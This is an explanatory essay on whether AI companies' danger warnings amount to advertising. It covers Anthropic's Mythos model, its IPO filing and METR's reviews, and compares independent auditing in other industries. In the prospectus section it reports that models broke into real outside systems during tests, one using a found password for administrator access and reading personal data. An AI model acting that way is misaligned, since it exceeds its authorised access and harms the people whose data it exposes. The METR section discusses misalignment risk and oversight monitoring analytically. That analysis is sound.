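Developers can also gain by overstating a danger. A warning that a chatbot gets medical questions wrong makes the product look worse, but a warning that a model could break into a bank's computers makes it look powerful. The skills a model needs to attack software also help it write and repair software, which customers pay for. Some critics therefore see companies' most alarming statements as a kind of advertising.

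### The argument that alarm sells

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden".

Alarm may also attract investors. Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. She added that the company courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. The State of AI, a news site, wrote that "doom talk has been good for Anthropic".

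Critics also suspect companies of using fear to shape regulation. If a law required $10 million of safety tests for each new model, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay for them, but a start-up might have to close. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of this kind of lobbying in 2023. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Neither was neutral. Meta was giving away its models and stood to lose from licensing rules, and Sacks worked for an administration that opposed state AI laws.

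### The argument that warnings cost money

A company that calls its own product dangerous gives officials a reason to restrict it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, treated the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its planned share sale. The withdrawal makes warning of danger look like a risky marketing strategy, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's warnings provoked the government.

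Anthropic's position on safety has also lost it customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about this refusal rather than a warning, but a company that only wanted to sound dangerous could have issued warnings while still accepting the contracts.

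Many people with less to gain share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, signed the same 2023 statement as the heads of the leading developers. The one-sentence statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic researcher had more recently resigned and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Some people suspected that this was a stunt to promote the coming share sale, but according to *The State of AI*, the theory didn't fit the details.

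Outside support for these warnings makes it implausible that companies invented the danger to sell products. It is weaker evidence that any particular model is dangerous, because outsiders often depend on the developer for information. For example, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat Anthropic's Mythos model as an urgent national security risk, relying partly on the company's internal assessments.

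### Was Claude Mythos Preview as dangerous as Anthropic said?

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The company gave it to selected organisations, instead of releasing it, so that they could secure their own software. This programme, called Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in credits.

An attacker needs both skills, but a model can be much better at one than the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore examined the public evidence for each claim separately.

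Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploiting flaws into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Epoch AI also found that sceptics who had argued the two models were equally capable had relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

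Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. If those organisations had previously recorded 100 a month, they would have recorded 242 and then 362. But they were also spending far more on the search. An organisation that searches four times as hard and finds 3.6 times as many flaws hasn't shown that its new model is better at finding them.

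The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already searched it for flaws with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. This was an unusually hard test, since those tools had probably left little to find. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

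The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similarly mixed result. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the testers couldn't determine whether it could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT.

Anthropic's warning was therefore well supported on exploiting flaws but less so on finding them. People who heard only that a model was too dangerous to release would have missed that distinction. Podcast host Rob Wiblin made an explainer video a few days after the announcement and later had to answer the charge that the video was alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

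None of this shows why Anthropic restricted the model. On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A company would follow that schedule whether it wanted to give defenders a head start or to get two months of publicity.

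### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic wrote its longest public account of danger for potential investors. On 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells stock to the public. Ortutay reports that the risk section took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

The length of Anthropic's risk disclosure is less unusual than it sounds. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that long lists of risks are common. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared how many words technology companies devoted to risk. Anthropic used 69,800, over four times Meta's 15,600. Quantinuum came second with 50,400, although it did not claim that its quantum computers might end civilisation.

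Securities law explains much of this caution. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for material misstatements in its filing even if they were innocent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Courts Cut Shareholders Slack on Section 11 Claims* (2020). The law firm, which later advised Anthropic on its filing, noted that individual defendants can avoid liability only by proving they acted in good faith. Coffee and Mitts (2025) describe the company's liability as close to strict and explain that Congress also wanted underwriters, accountants and directors to act as gatekeepers.

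If a company's filing contains a material misstatement, investors can recover losses below the offering price. Someone who bought 1,000 Anthropic shares at $83 and sold them at $60, for example, could claim up to $23,000. They would have to trace their shares to that filing, and would recover less if the company showed that something else caused part of the fall. By contrast, OpenAI's terms limit a free chatbot user's claims to $100.

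A company's lawyers have good reason to mention every possible harm, as they do in disclaimers for users, so a long list of things that "could" happen is weak evidence that the company expects them.

Statements about what has already happened are more informative. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). If it had written only that this might happen, investors could have accused it of misleading them. It also disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Mills reports, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information.

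The Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is accurate or adequate, according to a standard notice on the form's cover.

### What investors heard and users didn't

| | Investors | Users |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic described | Specific incidents and many possible disasters | Outputs that "may not always be accurate" |
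| Whose losses it described | Mainly the company's | The user's, in general terms |
| If a statement proves wrong | Liability even for an innocent misstatement | Terms that disclaim any warranty of accuracy |

Anthropic's IPO prospectus discussed AI's risks at length but gave little of the information a user needs, such as how often Claude misreads a blood test. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, pointed out that Anthropic described each harm as a possible cost to itself. The prospectus mentioned over-reliance once, in passing, and never mentioned deskilling, the loss of ability that can follow when professionals rely on AI.

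Chakravorti, a business school dean, proposed that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" telling people who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He based the comparison on a register of AI risks that he created, so he was also promoting his own project. However, anyone can search the filing for the missing words. The comparison shows only how Anthropic divided its attention in one document, not that talk of extinction makes readers care less about everyday harms.

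Legal liability may also make a company less candid. If a company expects lawyers to quote its warnings against it, it has a reason to make them vaguer. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes extensively about AI risk, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that Anthropic played down existential risk "quite a lot". He found that the company mentioned it only briefly and in the passive voice, writing that "concerns have been raised" about catastrophic risks to humanity. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September, Amodei had also warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

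This contrast counts against the simplest version of the advertising argument. If Anthropic mainly used alarm to attract investors, its most vivid warnings should have appeared in the document it wrote for them. But the contrast also suggests that executives speak more freely where a mistake has less serious consequences, and the public hears far more from interviews than from prospectuses. Anthropic also does not always choose the alarming message. In a separate report, which the evaluation group METR has reviewed, it rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as low.

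Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion on 19 November, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The share price is consistent with investors reading the warnings as evidence of a powerful product, dismissing them as legal routine, or believing them and expecting other people to bear most of the harm.

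### How much to believe a company that may gain from alarm

People can learn something from a warning without knowing the company's motives. How much they learn depends on how often the company would issue the same warning about a harmless model. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous and developers warn the public about 18 of them. The other 80 are harmless, but developers warn about some of those too, for publicity or out of excessive caution.

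| Harmless models that developers warn about | Total warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 80 | 22 | 82% |
| 24 of 80 | 42 | 43% |
| 48 of 80 | 66 | 27% |

Even in the last row, a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 27%. Someone who accepts the advertising argument should therefore discount warnings heavily but not ignore them.

An outside test can restore much of the credibility that company warnings lose through the discount. Suppose a government institute tests the 42 models in the middle row, and its test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. It would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and two of the 24 harmless ones, so a model with both a company warning and a failed outside test would be dangerous about 87% of the time. This works even if the test is imperfect, as long as the testers reach their result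 without relying on the company's claims.

Trust in a company's conduct is different from trust in its warnings. Someone could answer no to "Do you trust AI companies to develop AI responsibly?" and still believe a company that calls its model dangerous, because statements that seem to hurt the speaker's own interests are persuasive. That belief is less justified if the warning also helps to sell the product. Similarly, people may trust a regulator's test results but doubt that it will act on them, or trust scientists in general but not those who work for AI companies. Researchers can't separate these opinions if they ask only whether people "trust" each group.

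Even a believable warning may not help people protect themselves. Epoch AI concluded that if models like Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to fix software flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. For someone at home, that means installing updates promptly, which is more useful to know than whether Anthropic's model is too dangerous to release.

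## Independent inspection and labelling in other industries

An outside test helps people judge a company's claims only if the tester is willing to report a bad result. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own inspectors, which gives the inspectors a conflict of interest too. Field studies of pollution audits, credit ratings, restaurant grades and drug labels show which arrangements have worked better and how hard it is to prove that any of them made people safer.

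### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

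Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
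- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

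Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and inventing the readings.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know that this might happen. The results allow a direct comparison:

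| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit when re-checked | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The share of favourable readings that were false fell from about one in three to one in 12.

The auditors' figures for particles in boiler smoke were especially implausible. Under the old system, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. They also placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range.

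Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the reformed system. The improvement therefore came mainly from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme. This result also suggests that certificates and rotation rules, which applied under both systems, do little by themselves.

Plants responded to more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants made the estimated reduction larger, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

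The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off electricity. For plants just over the limit, fewer than 10% were that severe.

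Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks. They have slightly more evidence on the bonuses, which began a year later. Auditors in the reformed system reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonuses started, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The parts probably also depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose, and if plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work.

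Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now picks the auditor and the plants pay a fixed price. The polluters still pay for the audits, as tobacco money paid for the "truth" campaign, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

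India's national audit rules, issued in August 2025, follow the trial only in part. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that they bar auditors from inspecting companies with which they have ties and provide for random selection. But Mongabay India (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave the method of payment to later guidelines. State pollution boards have to act on the findings, but 5,671 of their 11,562 posts were vacant, so even accurate reports may go unread and do nothing to reduce pollution.

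### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the ratings and many regulations refer to them, but the borrower usually pays for them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied what happened when Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging borrowers in 1974, after its rival Moody's had already done so. While investors were still paying S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After the switch, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

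The agencies' most damaging failure involved securities backed by risky American mortgages. By April 2010, 93% of the subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 with the top rating, AAA, had fallen to junk status, as had 91% of those from 2007, according to the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010). Levin, who led a Senate investigation, quoted an S&P analyst who complained of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share".

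In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that predicted much higher default rates on risky mortgages, but it avoided applying the model to securities it had already rated. Moody's did the same with its own improved model. Levin also blamed other causes, including mortgage fraud and a lack of data on new kinds of loan, so we can't tell from these losses how much harm the payment system did.

A later study, *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025), isolates the conflict better. It examined loans whose interest rate automatically rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. On one such loan, a downgrade from A to A− could have cost Disney about $225,000 a year. Because the cost of a downgrade varies over the life of a loan, the researchers could compare an agency's treatment of the same borrower at different times.

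The rating agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a client in a given quarter when the downgrade would have cost the client one standard deviation more. S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over their mortgage ratings and renewed their commitment to quality, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that this weakened the pattern. The settlements left clients paying the agencies, unlike Gujarat's reform, which changed how auditors were paid.

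Herpfer and Maturana also found that knowing about a conflict mainly protected experts. The banks that made these loans charged more interest when the rating agency's conflict was greater, which suggests that they partly adjusted for inflated ratings. Mutual funds and other later buyers adjusted less, and the banks were more likely to sell them the loans for which the agency's conflict was greatest. Similarly, specialists may discount the claims in a developer's system card while ordinary users accept them.

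Selling other services to the same client can add to the problem. *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) found that rating agencies in India gave higher ratings to companies that also bought non-rating services from them. Those companies defaulted more often, and both effects grew with the amount they paid for the extra services.

Evidence that investors should pay instead is mixed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging borrowers, perhaps because a company that pays for a rating also provides more information. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* compared one agency paid by investors with three paid by borrowers. Of the borrower-paid agencies, S&P gave stricter and more accurate ratings than the investor-paid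 agency, while Fitch's ratings were more lenient and no more accurate. Investors also have interests of their own, since someone who already owns a bond won't welcome a downgrade. Changing who pays may therefore achieve little unless someone also checks the ratings.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Local governments inspect restaurants for hygiene, so restaurants don't hire their own inspectors. In 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C and having them post the grade for customers to see. Economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the posted grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and that hygiene scores rose by about 5%. They also found that an A grade brought in more revenue, although customers had not responded to hygiene scores before the grades were posted. Their study became a leading example of how a simple label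 can improve safety.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, concluded that the 20% finding did not hold up with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent effect.

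In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they acknowledged that the difference was pronounced only against the centre and north of the state, and was not statistically significant against the rest of the south. The end of a regional outbreak would produce this pattern. It could also appear if restaurants in neighbouring counties had also improved their hygiene, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

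Ho and colleagues didn't show that the grades failed. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so a study covering only a few years can easily find a large effect by chance, and more careful methods can miss a real one. Anyone evaluating warnings about rare AI failures would have the same difficulty.

Grades also depend on consistent inspections. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found problems in how authorities designed and ran grading systems. A grade has less effect if the business can decline it. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurant managers choose whether to receive one. The restaurants that accepted weren't consistently the better ones, although the theory of unravelling predicts that the better restaurants would all accept.

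The evidence is clearer that people respond to hygiene scores if they see them while choosing where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's official scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. Yelp then added an alert only for restaurants with poor scores, which reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The city already had the scores, so these effects came from where and how Yelp showed them.

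### Ratings of driver assistance

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates an AI product directly. In March 2024 it published its first ratings of the safeguards that prevent misuse of driver assistance systems and keep drivers paying attention. It tested 14 systems from nine carmakers, including Tesla, BMW, Ford and Mercedes-Benz. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to Telematics Wire's *IIHS introduces new ratings for partial driving automation systems*. The acceptable system was Lexus's Teammate, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024).

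These ratings assess the car's design rather than the wording of the manual, so a carmaker can't improve its score by adding another sentence about staying alert. The ratings would be useful to a buyer who doubts that the company's warnings are enough, and they don't require the carmaker to admit anything.

It isn't clear whether carmakers improved the safeguards in response, or how many of the 11 systems rated poor have got better, because IIHS doesn't appear to have published a second round of ratings. The announcements that IIHS (2026) listed up to late October covered other tests, such as crash prevention in vans and pickups.

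Carmakers have done well on a different IIHS test, which measures whether automatic brakes prevent a crash with the vehicle ahead. The year after IIHS made the test harder, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles it evaluated earned a good or acceptable rating (Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Make Big Strides in Front Crash Prevention*). IIHS later reported that more than 70% of 2025 models and 77% of 2026 models had reached that level. Carmakers might have improved their brakes anyway. They also have more reason to improve brakes than driver monitoring, because better brakes help sell cars, while repeated reminders to watch the road may annoy drivers.

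The car insurers that fund IIHS save money when there are fewer crashes. That is a secondary interest, but it mostly aligns with the driver's. Kelley Blue Book notes that IIHS can change its criteria more easily than the federal regulator, which has to follow a long process and consult the industry. Being able to change criteria quickly matters for products that change with every software update.

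### Drug facts boxes

Independent researchers can also rewrite a company's information. American drug advertisements carried a "brief summary" of the risks, usually a dense block of text. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School replaced it with a one-page table, called a drug facts box, that showed how often patients in trials benefited or had side effects with and without the drug.

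In 2009 they published two randomised trials of the boxes. One tested boxes for two heartburn drugs with 231 people, and the other tested boxes for two heart drugs with 219. Participants were aged 35 to 70, received advertisements with either the usual summary or a facts box, and answered questions by post (The Doctor Will See You Now). In the second trial, 72% of those with the box correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those with the usual summary. Among the latter group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold (Dartmouth Medicine). Most participants with a box correctly picked the better of two drugs, while most with the usual summary picked the wrong one (HCPLive).

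The trials tested the effect of a better document, not of a more independent author. The boxes contained figures on benefits that the usual summaries lacked. Manufacturers had been free to print the same table, but they had little reason to tell customers that a drug's benefit was ten times smaller than the customers thought. Participants answered a questionnaire, so the results don't show whether patients took different drugs or became healthier.

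Schwartz and Woloshin argued that the FDA already had the necessary evidence. Its reviewers spend up to a year on the data from drug trials, but "in many cases, information gets lost between FDA review and the approved label", Schwartz and Woloshin wrote in an article quoted by Dartmouth Medical School (2009). They and Welch wanted FDA staff to write the boxes and keep them up to date, according to MM+M (2009). Someone could similarly turn the results in a long system card into a table of how often a chatbot gets particular kinds of question wrong. That person would need access to the results, whereas the FDA can demand trial data from drug companies before approving a product.

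### Britain's gambling levy

British gambling companies chose how much to contribute to research, education and treatment until April 2025, when a compulsory levy replaced the voluntary system. The regulator can suspend or revoke the licence of a company that doesn't pay (Public Gaming).

Half the money from the British levy on gambling operators goes to treatment through the National Health Service and its Scottish and Welsh counterparts, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. When the government confirmed the plan, it said the industry would have no say in how the money was used, according to Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*. This removes the threat that a company will stop paying for research or education it dislikes.

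The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, the minister Ian Murray said in a parliamentary answer (Murray (2026), in *Gambling*). In April 2026 the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, which handles prevention in England, named the recipients of its first grants. According to SBC News (2026), the budget was £25.4 million and the recipients included the charities GamCare and YGAM. In July, the Gambling Commission announced that money from settlements with companies would go to the Treasury, partly to avoid a second funding system alongside the levy (*Consolidated Fund to receive regulatory settlement money*, 2026).

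These early figures cover the money coming in and don't measure whether fewer people are being harmed. Murray expected the first annual report in the summer of 2026, but that too was to cover how the money had been spent. The levy also leaves some recipients partly dependent on gambling revenue, because companies pay according to their previous year's business and the prevention budget will shrink if people gamble less. It is still a considerable improvement on donations, since no company can punish a particular charity for an unwelcome campaign by cutting its funding.

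### Features that mattered

Five features recur in these cases, and they apply equally to anyone who audits an AI developer:

- Who appoints the inspector. Gujarat's plants lost the power to shop for a lenient auditor, while borrowers can still choose among rating agencies.
- Who pays, and on what terms. Company money is less of a problem when the amount is fixed or compulsory and doesn't depend on the findings.
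- Who re-checks the work. Random re-checks exposed false audits within weeks, whereas many investors learned that mortgage ratings were wrong only after losing money.
- Who controls publication. A restaurant that can decline a grade, or a manufacturer that writes its own label, can leave out what customers most need.
- Whether users see the result when they are making a decision. Yelp's alerts and the drug facts boxes used information that already existed but that most people would never have looked up.

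## Independent evaluation of AI developers

Several outside bodies now examine AI developers' models and claims, though none is equivalent to a restaurant inspector. They differ most in how they get their information. The EU's AI Office can demand it by law, and Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, described the office as the first regulator with binding powers over the most advanced AI. The American and British government institutes, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, test models that developers agree to share. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their systems, also needs developers' cooperation. Epoch AI, the academic transparency index and the consumer group Consumer Reports rely mostly on information that any researcher or customer can obtain.

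| Body | Access | Funding | Who appoints it | Who controls publication | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Legal powers | EU budget | EU law | The office, within confidentiality rules | Regulators and developers |
| CAISI and AI Security Institute | Developers grant it | Governments | Governments | The institutes, within their agreements with developers | Officials and specialists |
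| METR | Developers grant it | Donations, plus a small EU contract | The developer invites it | METR, though a developer may redact | Specialists, officials and journalists |
| Epoch AI | Mostly public | Donations, plus contracts that include AI companies | It chooses its own projects | Epoch AI | Researchers, officials and journalists |
| Transparency index | Public documents and companies' submissions | Universities and grants | Its researchers choose the companies | Its researchers | Policymakers and business customers |
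| Consumer Reports | The same as a customer's | Members and donors | It chooses its own projects | Consumer Reports | Consumers |

A developer can do little to stop Consumer Reports or the index's publisher from releasing bad news, but neither can see the developer's internal evidence. METR sees far more of that evidence, but only on terms that each developer agrees to.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

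METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It later explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that these tests should not be called audits. By contrast, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026.

The October review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It based the argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also included a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

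In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Their agreement may therefore not last as Anthropic trains more capable models. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

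After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could share that judgement without revealing the examples, which is the main benefit of letting an outsider read confidential material.

METR had already criticised a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

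By August, Anthropic was telling the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was true, but it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.2.

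In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July.

In these three cases, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but criticised the evidence or the details. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk was low and the reports were weak, but so would an evaluator that was willing to criticise a company's methods and reluctant to call its models dangerous. The honest explanation is more likely because METR published the awkward finding about the threshold.

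### More access, more redactions

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing from the company. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team has six people, who get company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information.

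In November, Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still freely publish their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

So the public saw less of the evidence under the better terms, presumably because METR had seen much more that was confidential. That isn't inevitable, because METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot assessment earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that it left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

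A veto over publication is still worse than redaction. Suppose evaluators review ten risk reports and reject the conclusions of four, and the developers block those four reviews. The public sees six favourable reviews and has no reason to suspect that others exist. When a developer redacts evidence and the evaluator can disclose the redaction, readers at least know that something is missing. METR had the right to disclose redactions, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

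Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had warned in September that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with settled rules. AI companies don't make standardised claims about losing control of their models, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine. The November assessment illustrates her point. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which other researchers could have helped to choose between.

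Developers have a legitimate reason to limit what information they let out. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, according to its post *How We Protect Confidential Information*. This protects secrets, but it also means outsiders must depend on what METR is able to tell them.

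### How much an audit can establish

Readers need to know how thorough an evaluation was before they can interpret its conclusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and their suggested baseline for all advanced AI |
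| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and look more widely | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the best audits available in January could not rule out that a company had deceived its auditor, for instance by never mentioning a test with a bad result.

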